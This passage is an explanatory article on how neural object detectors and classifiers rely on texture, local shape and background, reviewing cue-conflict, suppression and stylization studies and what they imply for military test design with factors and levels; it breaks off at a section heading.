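# Texture and background reliance in neural object detectors, and what it means for test factors

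## What a detector learns, and what a test factor assumes

Object detection is the task of finding objects in an image, drawing a box around each one and labeling it. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which are programs with a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that a computer sets by working through example images. Biologists use detectors to count animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and armed forces want them for picking out vehicles in aerial images.

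Experiments since 2018 have shown that such networks often rely on cues other than an object's shape. These may include its surface texture, the background, or the objects that usually appear near it. This complicates reporting how well a detector works. A military tester typically sorts results by conditions such as terrain and target type, and gives a detection rate for each. If detection depends on something in the image that the tester didn't record, the rate reported for "woodland" may apply only to the particular wood used in the test.

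### Training a classifier

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole image or crop. People collect images and label each one, say "tank" or "no tank". The network turns each image into a probability for every possible label, and a loss function turns those probabilities into a penalty. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A network that gives a tank picture 0.9 for "tank" gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 gets about 2.3. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this on batch after batch of images, many thousands of times.

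No one in this loop marks which pixels belong to the tank. The label covers the whole picture, so the model can lower its penalty by using anything in the picture that correlates with the label. Suppose a team photographs its tanks only in woodland and takes its "no tank" pictures on open farmland. The rules "hull, turret and gun barrel, so tank" and "trees, so tank" both get every training picture right, so the loss function cannot separate them.

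Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) review failures of this sort in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and point to the loss and the optimiser as causes. With cross-entropy, learning tends to stop once one simple predictor works, and the usual optimisers also tend to favour simple functions. Trees fill the frame in every one of the team's tank pictures, while the tank appears from the front, from the side or half behind a bank, so the trees are plausibly easier to learn.

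In a toy demonstration in the review, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved around, because it had learned location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. The example was deliberately designed to make the network easy to fool, and according to the review, a convolutional network (the standard type for images, which applies the same small filters everywhere) could not have relied on location in this way. Still, the example shows that the training data alone did not determine which rule the network would learn.

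Developers normally split their images at random into a training set and a test set, so the same coincidence appears in both. A detector that had learned the rule "trees, so tank" would score perfectly on the team's test set. To expose the rule, somebody has to test the detector on images of a tank on sand, or of a wood with no tank in it.

### Names for the cues

A photograph of that tank in its wood contains several kinds of evidence, and the words for them need to stay apart.

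Texture is a fine, repeating surface pattern, such as camouflage paint, the mesh of a net, or the grainy speckle in a radar image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define it as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a wall of many bottles counts as a texture even though a single bottle is an object. Shape is the outline of the tank (global shape) and the form of its parts, such as road wheels and hatches (local shape). The background is everything in the image outside the tank. Context is the background plus the other objects that usually appear with a tank, such as a fuel truck.

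A shortcut is a cue, such as the trees, that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the object and can fail elsewhere. In the 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues use the word more widely, for any decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but badly on other data. A model that relied only on camouflage paint would also qualify. The narrow sense is more useful to a tester because texture and background mislead a model under different conditions. Paint moves with the tank, though it can be changed, while the trees stay behind. Texture can still mislead a model, and in the 2018 experiments several well-known classifiers mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape.

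Background shortcuts occur outside toy problems. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows run through a commercial recognition service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. Three photographs are too few to measure the problem. A medical case in the 2020 review is more worrying for testers. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

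### How a detector proposes and scores boxes

A detector has a harder job than a classifier because it must also locate the object. Later designs differ a good deal from *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), but it shows the steps clearly. Convolutional layers first reduce the image to a grid of roughly 2,400 positions, each with a list of numbers that summarises the patch around it. At every position, a small network starts from nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three proportions, which makes about 20,000 anchors for a typical image. For each anchor, the network outputs a score for "object or not" and a correction to the edges of the box. Where several of the resulting proposals overlap heavily, the system keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. A second stage then takes the best few hundred, gives each a class label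 and tightens its edges.

The training label for each anchor depends on how much it overlaps the boxes that people drew. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An anchor is labelled "object" if its overlap with a drawn box is above 0.7, or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is labelled "not object" if its overlap with every drawn box is below 0.3. Training ignores the rest. Each training batch consists of 256 anchors from one image, at most half of them labelled "object".

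A detector's negative examples come from the same picture as the tank, so they are patches of the same woods. Training repeatedly penalizes the network for treating trees as evidence of a tank, so it has to find something that separates the tank's patch from the patch beside it. A classifier trained on whole images does not get these negative examples, so findings about classifiers do not automatically carry over to detectors.

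The protection is only partial, though. In the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues used, the score at each position can draw on an area 228 pixels across, while the smallest anchors are about 128 pixels square. For an object of that size, more than two thirds of the input to the score lies outside the box. "Dark block with trunks above it and churned earth below" is enough to separate a tank from the next patch, but most of that description no longer applies on sand. The biggest anchors are 512 pixels square, larger than the area the score draws on, so at this stage the surroundings can matter most for small targets, such as distant vehicles. Finding out whether a trained detector uses the surroundings takes an experiment.

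Newer designs change which parts of an image a detector can use as evidence. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the separate proposal step and predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) describes as generally faster, with perhaps a slight loss of accuracy. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network in which every part of the input can influence every other part. DETR fills a fixed number of slots, each with either a labelled box or "no object". Training matches every true object to exactly one slot, so the system doesn't need a step to remove duplicates. DETR did better than a strong Faster R-CNN on large objects, which its designers attribute to these long-range connections, and worse on small ones. The designers consider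 it an advantage that the model can use the whole image as context, but this also gives the model more opportunity to use background such as woodland as a shortcut.

Many readers will probably know this subject through an undocumented story in which the army trains a network to spot tanks in photographs. The network works well, then fails, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the many versions, found no primary source. The versions disagree about the decade, the weather and whose tanks they were, and the earliest in print dates from 1992. The story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a meeting in the 1960s, when he suggested that somebody's tank-finding network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He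 did not claim that anyone checked. The essay points out that a network relying on overall brightness cannot locate the tank in the picture, so a detector could hardly fail in quite that way. It also argues that serious failures from biased data are not especially common in practice. Testing detectors in unfamiliar scenes can check this claim.

### Counting the errors

Each box that survives comes with a confidence score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines this as the "object or not" score multiplied by the class probability, and the system reports only boxes that score above a chosen threshold. A reported box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box by at least 0.5, the rule that Beery and colleagues adopted. A missed detection, or false negative, is an object with no correct box. A false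 alarm is a reported box that matches no object. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

A shortcut can cause either a miss or a false alarm. The tank that scored 0.8 under trees may score 0.3 on sand and fall below the threshold, while a log pile in a clearing may score above it. If testers only drive real targets past the sensor, they will find the misses but not false alarms like the log pile.

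Average precision combines both errors in one number. The calculation sorts all the boxes from the whole test set by confidence and goes down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of all the objects that the detector has found so far. Average precision is roughly the mean of the precision over all levels of recall. For example, if there are four tanks and the boxes in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth tank, which contributes 0, so the score is 2.75 divided by 4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks differ in the details. The COCO test that Carion and colleagues used averages the result over several overlap thresholds, and when there are several classes, people usually report the mean across them.

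The score is useful for ranking detectors, but it doesn't show which objects a detector missed. If a test set has 90 tanks in woodland and 10 on sand, a detector that finds all the woodland tanks, misses all the tanks on sand and raises no false alarms still scores 0.90.

### Factors, levels and runs

Test engineers have long avoided the trouble with single scores by varying the conditions on purpose and reporting results for each. *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), from the office that oversees operational testing in the US Department of Defense (DOT&E), explains the method. A factor is a variable that the tester expects to affect the outcome, and its levels are the values it takes. Terrain might have the levels woodland and desert, target type the levels tank and truck, and light the levels day and night. A run is one trial at one combination of levels. Three factors with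 two levels each make eight combinations, and one run at each is enough to estimate the overall average, the effect of each factor alone, and the interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, for example if woodland hides trucks but not tanks.

No test can vary every factor, so the tester may hold some constant and let others vary while recording their values. The tester treats the rest as noise. In the training material's example of an attack helicopter test, the noise includes weather, pilot skill and fatigue.

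Suppose the detector finds 14 of the 20 tanks in the woodland runs. The tester records 70 per cent for "woodland, tank" and treats that as a property of the detector under those conditions. This makes sense if two images with the same factor levels are about equally hard for the system. The tester makes that assumption by pooling the 20 images, even without stating it.

Now let half the woodland images contain the kind of tree line the model met in training, and half a kind it did not. Say it finds 95 per cent of the tanks in familiar woodland and 45 per cent in the unfamiliar kind. (The numbers are invented.) With a share $q$ of familiar scenes, the rate in the box is

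$$0.95\,q + 0.45\,(1-q)$$

which is 70 per cent when $q$ is one half. If only a fifth of the scenes in actual use are familiar, the rate is 55 per cent. The detector is the same and so are the recorded levels.

Equal difficulty is a stricter condition than the tester needs. If the test draws its scenes from the same mix as later use, 70 per cent is an accurate average, even though it describes neither kind of wood. The results are misleading when the mix differs, or when the unrecorded cue is correlated with a level. DOT&E recommends running the trials in random order to guard against unknown influences. This protects against the effect of a crew improving with practice, but it doesn't help with the unrecorded cue if every woodland run takes place in the same wood.

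Human-designed sensors have the problem too. The same training material describes a submarine's mine-detection sonar that seemed to get worse between two tests. When the analysts split the results by type of mine, the sonar's performance had not changed significantly, and the whole apparent decline came from a different mix of mines in the second minefield. They could see this because they knew the type of each mine. With a neural network, the variable that matters might be the species of tree, the wear on the paint or the source of the pictures, and the test plan may not record it. If the model relies on cues that the factors do not record, the assumption of equal difficulty may not hold.

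## Testing whether a classifier goes by texture or by shape

A test plan that lists "tank" as a target type doesn't specify the tank's surface. This omission would not matter if a network recognised tanks by shape, because a crew can repaint a vehicle overnight but can't easily change its hull and turret. Until 2018 most researchers assumed that networks did recognise objects by shape. On the usual account, the early layers of a convolutional network respond to edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car.

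Some results did not fit the view that networks recognise objects by shape. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers had destroyed the overall layout and kept only the texture, but did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no surface texture. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches and ignore how the patches fit together. They tested them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of a truck, a BagNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of the test pictures.

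### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, tested the two explanations against each other. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, truck and airplane. Human volunteers and four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) identified nearly all of them correctly, in colour or in grey. When the researchers filled each outline with black, or kept only the edges, the networks did much worse than the people.

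The networks may have done badly on black silhouettes because silhouettes lack texture, or because such pictures look very different from the natural photographs the networks were trained on. Networks often do badly on any picture that differs a lot from their training data, so the test could not separate the two causes. The researchers therefore wanted fairly natural-looking images in which shape indicated one answer and texture another.

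They used the 160 photographs as sources of shape and collected 48 pictures of texture, three for each category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured objects they were pictures of many copies side by side, such as a display full of clocks. The researchers replaced any source picture that one or more of the four networks misclassified. If a network can't recognise elephant skin by itself, its answer to a cat covered in elephant skin doesn't show whether it goes by texture or by shape.

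The test images were made with style transfer, which uses a trained network to merge the shape in one picture with the texture of another. The program runs the object photograph through the network and stores the filter responses, which preserve the positions of things in the picture. It then runs the texture picture through and records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, averaged over the whole picture. This table of averages, called a Gram matrix, contains no information about position. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it has roughly the layout of the photograph and the Gram matrix of the texture.

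The 160 shapes and 48 textures could make 7,680 images. The researchers made 1,280, because one volunteer could get through that many in a 47-minute session. This gave five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The researchers left out of the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200.

Ten volunteers saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut short further processing in the brain, since the networks make only a single pass over an image. The volunteers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers gave them instructions that favoured neither texture nor shape, and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers also mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted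 as "cat".

Shape bias is a ratio. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

The shape bias counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. The volunteers had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, had 22.1 per cent, so nearly four in five of its counted answers matched the texture. VGG-16 had 17.2 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2 and AlexNet 42.9. Given a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64 per cent to "Indian elephant", and its top three guesses included no kind of cat. In a control experiment, ten more volunteers were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

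### Retraining on repainted images

The texture bias could have come from the design of convolutional networks or from their training images. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph takes on the style of a painting picked at random from about 79,000. A lemur's outline mostly survives this, but the painting's texture replaces its fur and doesn't help to predict the label. The researchers used a different, faster style transfer method from the one used to make the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test simply by getting used to one method's output.

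A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent instead of 22. The same design could therefore learn to use shape, and the researchers put the bias down to the training data: if texture is enough to label ImageNet, nothing pushes the network to learn more. The repainting did remove the local cues. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 10 per cent when it trained and tested on repainted pictures, down from 70 per cent on ordinary ones. ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right label in its top five for only 16.4 per cent of repainted images, while the repainted version managed 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs. (Ordinary training gives 92.9.)

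The paper's title states that more shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, but its results support this less clearly. The network trained only on repainted pictures had the high shape bias, but its best guess was right for 60.2 per cent of ordinary photographs, against 76.1 per cent for the standard network. It also did slightly worse on a benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images. As the base of a Faster R-CNN detector, it scored 70.6 in average precision, against 70.7 for the standard network. The improvements came from training on repainted and ordinary pictures together, which raised the detector's score to 74.0, or 75.1 after extra training on ordinary pictures. More varied training data could explain these gains without shape bias.

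### Objections to the cue-conflict test

The test became the standard way to measure shape bias, and detailed criticism took some years to build up. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer repaints the entire frame, so an image of an airplane with the texture of clocks also has clocks all over the sky. A convolutional network pools evidence from every position, so the texture contributes from a much larger area than the airplane does.

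Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, and it held up. They ran 86 models on object-masked images, in which the conflicting texture covers only the object and the background is blank. Masking raised shape bias consistently and substantially across the models, though it should have made little difference if shape bias measured how well a model handles shape. For standard networks, the increase was about as large as the one that training on stylized images had produced on the original test. There was a hint of this in a control experiment from the 2018 study, where the researchers filled object silhouettes with texture on a white background. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on those images, though the researchers found them hard to interpret.

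Another complaint is that style transfer copies colour and pieces of local shape along with texture, so a boat with the texture of chairs may contain recognisable bits of chair. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture only 42 per cent. They also agreed less about texture than shape, scoring 0.29 and 0.73 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This matters for the human result too, because some of the volunteers in 2018 may have clicked on the shape only because they could not make out the texture.

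The volunteers also answered by clicking on small silhouette icons, which Burgert and colleagues argue may have nudged unsure people towards shape. The concern is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown. In their own experiment they replaced the icons with written class names but did not use cue-conflict images, so the results can't show how much of the 95.9 per cent is due to the icons. The effect would have to be large to close the gap with ResNet-50.

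A more serious problem for a tester is that the ratio ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. Kim and colleagues compare a model that gives the shape for 8 per cent of images and the texture for 2 per cent with another that gives them for 80 and 20 per cent. With 1,200 images, the weak model gives 96 shape answers and 24 texture answers, and the strong model gives 960 and 240. Both score 0.8 (96/120 and 960/1,200), although the weak model's other 1,080 answers match neither. The weak model's score is also less certain because it rests on only 120 answers. If the images were independent, the 95 per cent margin would be about 7 percentage points for the weak model and 2 for the strong one. The real margins are probably wider because the test reuses the same 48 textures.

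A network's shape bias can also rise without the network recognising more shapes. Suppose it gives the shape for 20 per cent of images and the texture for 70 per cent, a shape bias of 0.22. If a change to its training cuts the texture answers to 20 per cent and leaves the shape answers at 20 per cent, its shape bias rises to 0.5.

A last objection is that the test ignores some of the network's answers. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test counts only those that belong to the 16 categories. If the network's best guess is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that on cue-conflict images the average convolutional network named the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent when all classes counted, compared with 20 and 30 per cent with the restricted list. For ResNet-50 the ratio barely changes (0.19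 with all classes and 0.22 with the restricted list), so the restriction mostly hides how often the network names neither the shape nor the texture.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than setting the cues against each other. A network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, perhaps because the texture is more conspicuous, yet still classify accurately without it.

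A bilateral filter reduced texture by replacing each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. This blurs fur and paint patterns but keeps strong edges sharp, because the colours on either side are too different to mix. Cutting the image into square tiles and shuffling them disrupted shape. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the outline (global shape) but leaves many parts whole, and a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts (local shape) too. Converting the image to grey removed colour. The test set had 50 photographs for each of 16 categories, and 20 people did the same task under the same conditions as the networks.

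A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, 83 per cent without global shape and only 28 per cent without local shape. People kept 98 per cent without texture, 97 per cent without global shape and 76 per cent without local shape. This suggests that the network depends most on local shape, the form of an object's parts. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the 2018 result may also have reflected reliance on local shape, because its "textures" contained pieces of objects.

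Some of this disagreement is over definitions. In the 2018 study, repeated objects count as texture, so a row of identical road wheels along the side of a tank could be classed as either texture or shape.

The 80 per cent is probably higher than the network would manage on typical photographs. The researchers picked the photographs that another ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, adding some by hand for three categories, and easy pictures usually contain several good cues. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24 per cent when shuffling removed local shape. Shuffling caused the greater loss in 88 per cent of classes, but losing more than a third of accuracy to reduced texture is still a large loss. By the researchers' own measurements, the filter also left about half of the fine detail in place,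 so none of these figures strictly measures accuracy without texture.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. To check the effect of these edges, the researchers laid only the grid lines over unshuffled images. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone cut ResNet-50's score to 0.54, while full shuffling cut it to 0.07. Most of the drop comes from the disrupted shape, but some comes from the false edges.

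For military use, the most important finding is that the result depends on the type of imagery. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on everyday photographs, medical images and overhead images. Reducing texture did little harm to networks fine-tuned on everyday photographs but caused substantial losses on all five overhead data sets. Shuffling the tiles hurt less on overhead images than on everyday photographs. Removing colour also caused large losses in the overhead networks, and the medical networks depended on colour most.

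The experiment doesn't show how a vehicle classifier would behave, so it isn't evidence that overhead detectors find vehicles by their paint. The overhead data sets mostly consist of land cover and whole scenes, such as farmland, beaches and residential areas. A field has a texture but not much of an outline, so texture is useful for labelling fields. A truck seen from above does have an outline, which a vehicle classifier might use. The experiment does show that a finding about photographs of cats and cars need not hold for overhead imagery. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the loss from suppressing texture or colour by up to 20 per cent in some cases.

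### Testing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict test. It has 20 classes of 300 images each, 6,000 in all. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and honeycomb.

Each image contains only one cue. For a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior to remove the surface pattern and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. For a texture image, the program cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, so that they contain no outline, and rearranges them to fill the frame. The researchers then discarded images that hadn't worked. People recognised 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures, far better than they did on the cue-conflict images.

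The scoring uses the network's full ranking of all its classes. If the correct class for image $i$ comes in at rank $r_i$, the image scores $1/r_i$, and the sensitivity to a cue is the average over the $N$ images that test it:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If a network sees three drawings of clocks and ranks "clock" first, second and tenth, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts second and tenth place equally as misses. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Because it is a ratio, it could hide a weak model just as shape bias does, so both sensitivities need to appear beside it.

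On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues give ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. (The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) ResNet-50 is about equally good with either cue. The 0.49 doesn't quite refute the 0.77, though, because REFINED-BIAS never puts the two cues in the same image. A network could do equally well with each cue by itself and still go with the texture when they disagree. Kim and colleagues maintain that their test measures preference more accurately, but it more directly measures competence with each cue. A tester needs to know about both preference and competence.

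The 0.49 also depends on the choice of classes. When the researchers repeated their comparison of training methods on classes without a distinctive shape or surface, the methods meant to encourage reliance on shape no longer produced a significant shift towards it. It is not clear that tanks and trucks are closer to distinctive classes such as hourglasses than to these ambiguous ones.

The new test is most useful for exposing false gains, where a network's shape bias rises but its ability to recognise shapes does not. Adversarial training trains a network on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. On cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 with the strongest version of this training had a shape bias of 0.74, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary network. But it was worse at recognising shapes in the line drawings, with a shape sensitivity of 0.43 compared with 0.56.

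Kim and colleagues also measured the network that had given the best detector in 2018, which was trained on stylized and ordinary images and then further on ordinary ones. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images was 0.23, practically the same as the ordinary network's. Its shape sensitivity, however, had risen from 0.56 to 0.68, an improvement that the shape bias score doesn't reflect.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models

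The 2018 experiments covered only convolutional networks. Later studies added vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and vision-language models, which learn to match images with captions. The table shows the share of its accuracy each model kept in the suppression tests of Burgert and colleagues.

| Model | Type | Texture reduced | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
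| Humans | | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | convolutional | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | convolutional | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | convolutional | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Swin | transformer | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | vision-language | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in how the network was trained, yet their scores for local shape differ more than those of any two modern networks. "Modern training" here means training for much longer, on images that have been automatically mixed, cropped and partly erased. The standard vision transformer, ViT, does about as well as the ResNet-50 trained this way, which gives little support to the popular idea that transformers use shape by design. Modern training doesn't always help. MobileNetV3, a small network of the sort that might run on a drone, kept only 0.76 with reduced texture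 and 0.22 with disrupted local shape.

Kim and colleagues found something similar with their drawings. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe had a shape sensitivity of 0.83, against 0.72 for a standard ViT, though they do not compare the two families directly because the training methods differed. Among transformers, Swin, which gathers information locally first and then more widely, was more sensitive to shape than ViT (0.80 against 0.72 for the base-size models). On the cue-conflict images, however, Swin appeared less biased towards shape than ViT, so choosing between them on shape bias would have favoured ViT, which was worse at recognising outlines.

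The visual-anagrams study by Doshi and colleagues uses a more demanding test. An image generator produces 16 square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a model can't tell them apart by texture, and it gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. A model guessing among the nine animals would get about one pair in 81 right. ResNet-50 got 17 per cent of the 72 pairs right and an ordinary ViT got 24 per cent, a difference of five pairs. SigLIP, a vision-language model with the same transformer design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as that ViT, got 78 per cent.

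Captions can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2, a transformer trained without captions or labels, reached 61 per cent. When the researchers let each patch in DINOv2's middle layers exchange information only with its near neighbours, the score collapsed. When they blocked only the near neighbours, it hardly changed. The model needs to relate parts that are far apart, and ordinary supervised training seems to do little to teach this.

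Burgert and colleagues and Doshi and colleagues place vision-language models near the top for use of shape. In both studies an ordinary vision transformer of the same size did worse, so a tester can't judge how well a model uses shape just from knowing that it is a transformer. Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a family of vision-language models, separately from the other models and found a preference for shape, but they also found one in DINOv2.

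The studies disagree about how much training on stylized images increases the use of shape. Geirhos and colleagues found a huge rise in shape bias, Kim and colleagues found moderate gains in shape sensitivity, and Doshi and colleagues found little or no gain on the anagrams. The most likely reason is that the tests measure different abilities, since a network can recognise the contour of an elephant's trunk without checking where the trunk joins the body. The studies also disagree about suppression as a method. When Kim and colleagues applied the measure of Burgert and colleagues to networks trained to use shape, it did not show the expected shift. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it appears, because Kim and colleagues themselves decided what shift to expect.

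### What a tester should run and report

Shape bias results depend so much on the training recipe and type of imagery that a published value for ResNet-50 cannot replace a test of the actual system. The tester should use the final weights and crops of the real targets from the real sensor.

Suppression is the easiest useful check. It compares the classifier's accuracy on the original crops with its accuracy on crops whose surface has been smoothed at several strengths, crops in grey if the sensor records colour, crops with shuffled tiles, and control crops with only the grid lines drawn on. Testers should report plain accuracy for every condition and target type before working out any ratios. If smoothing makes the classifier get two more tanks in a hundred wrong, paint probably matters little. If it gets thirty more wrong, the test needs more than one paint scheme, and the report should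 record which one each vehicle had.

A conflict test shows which cue the classifier follows when shape and texture disagree. The test puts a truck's camouflage on a tank and a tank's on a truck, keeping the new surface inside the outline and leaving the background unchanged. The classifier should be free to choose any class it can output, including "no target", and the results should give the number of answers that matched the shape, the surface and neither, out of all the images. Suppose 200 images give 90 shape answers, 30 surface answers and 80 of neither. The shape bias, which leaves out the 80, is 0.75, but the classifier got 55 per cent of the vehicles wrong. It also helps to have a few people label the images, using written class names instead of icons, to check that both cues are recognisable.

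The suppression test is most likely to go wrong on small targets. The filter settings of Burgert and colleagues suit pictures 224 pixels across, in which the object is usually large. On a truck only 30 pixels long, a filter that averages over a window of about 12 pixels can remove the wheels and the cab along with the paint. The tester would then mistake the loss of shape for reliance on texture. The filter should be weaker for smaller targets, and checking how much edge structure survives, as Burgert and colleagues did, will show when it is too strong.

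A strong shape result also does not guarantee good performance when an object is partly hidden. A camouflage net or a bank of earth hides the outline but leaves patches of surface visible, so a classifier that depends on the outline may do worse there than one that uses both cues. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

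Shape bias is also a poor guide to whether a model ignores the background. Across the 86 models tested by Doshi and colleagues, shape bias had a correlation of only 0.32 with a measure of relying on the object instead of its background. The anagram score had a correlation of 0.76 with the same measure, but a correlation across published models doesn't show that any particular model ignores the background. All of these tests use classifiers, so detectors need separate surface tests that count missed boxes as well as wrong labels.

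## Changing the surface of the object in tests of detectors

When an object has an unfamiliar surface, a classifier can only get the label wrong, but a detector can also miss the object. For example, a detector might correctly box a tank whose strange paint stands out against the trees but label it a truck. If the paint blended into the trees, the detector might report nothing.

Learning where objects end could make a detector rely more on outlines. But most detectors start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, and the stage that labels the boxes works much like a classifier. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) tested detectors directly by swapping random patches inside each object until its shape was barely recognisable. In most categories the detector's confidence hardly changed, which the paper interprets as confirmation of a bias towards local texture. A swapped patch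 can still contain a whole wheel or window, though, so the result also fits the reliance on local shape that Burgert and colleagues found in classifiers.

### Restyling the COCO photographs

*Trapped in texture bias?* (Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, of 68 trained models on 61 versions of the same photographs. Nearly all the models do instance segmentation, meaning they label each object and mark its pixels. The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have traced the objects' outlines.

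The researchers gave each photograph the look of a randomly chosen painting, using the same fast method that produced Stylized-ImageNet. An encoder network $f$ turns the photograph $c$ and the painting $s$ into filter responses. A step called AdaIN shifts and stretches the photograph's responses until each filter has the same average and spread as it has for the painting. A decoder network $g$ then turns the result back into a picture. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the painting's style goes in:

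$$T(c,s,\alpha) = g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s))\big)$$

The picture takes on the full style at $\alpha = 1$ and should be the original photograph at $\alpha = 0$. Even at $\alpha = 0$, though, passing it through the encoder and decoder slightly changes its texture and edges. The restyled pictures, known as Stylized COCO, therefore contain both this damage and the new texture, and either could lower a model's accuracy.

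To separate the two, the researchers made a control series by mixing pixels. Here $t_\alpha$ is the picture that the first method produces at the same setting:

$$P(c,t_\alpha,\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\,t_\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, the control picture is 70 per cent untouched photograph, so the original edges and surfaces stay visible over more of the range. The control series starts from the intact photograph and the main series from the damaged one, so the difference between their results at $\alpha = 0$ shows the effect of damage alone. Further losses as $\alpha$ rises come mostly from the new texture, though strong restyling also removes some detail inside the object. This method separates the effects of damage and texture poorly for small objects, because their edge maps in the main series were almost as far from the original at $\alpha = 0$ as at $\alpha = 1$.

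Strong restyling can also erase an object's outline and blend it into the background. A model that misses such an object may do so because the shape is gone, rather than because it relies on texture. The researchers therefore used the traced outlines to make two more sets, one with only the objects restyled and one with only the background restyled. Each of the three sets has 20 copies, which makes 61 versions including the original photographs.

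### What the models lost

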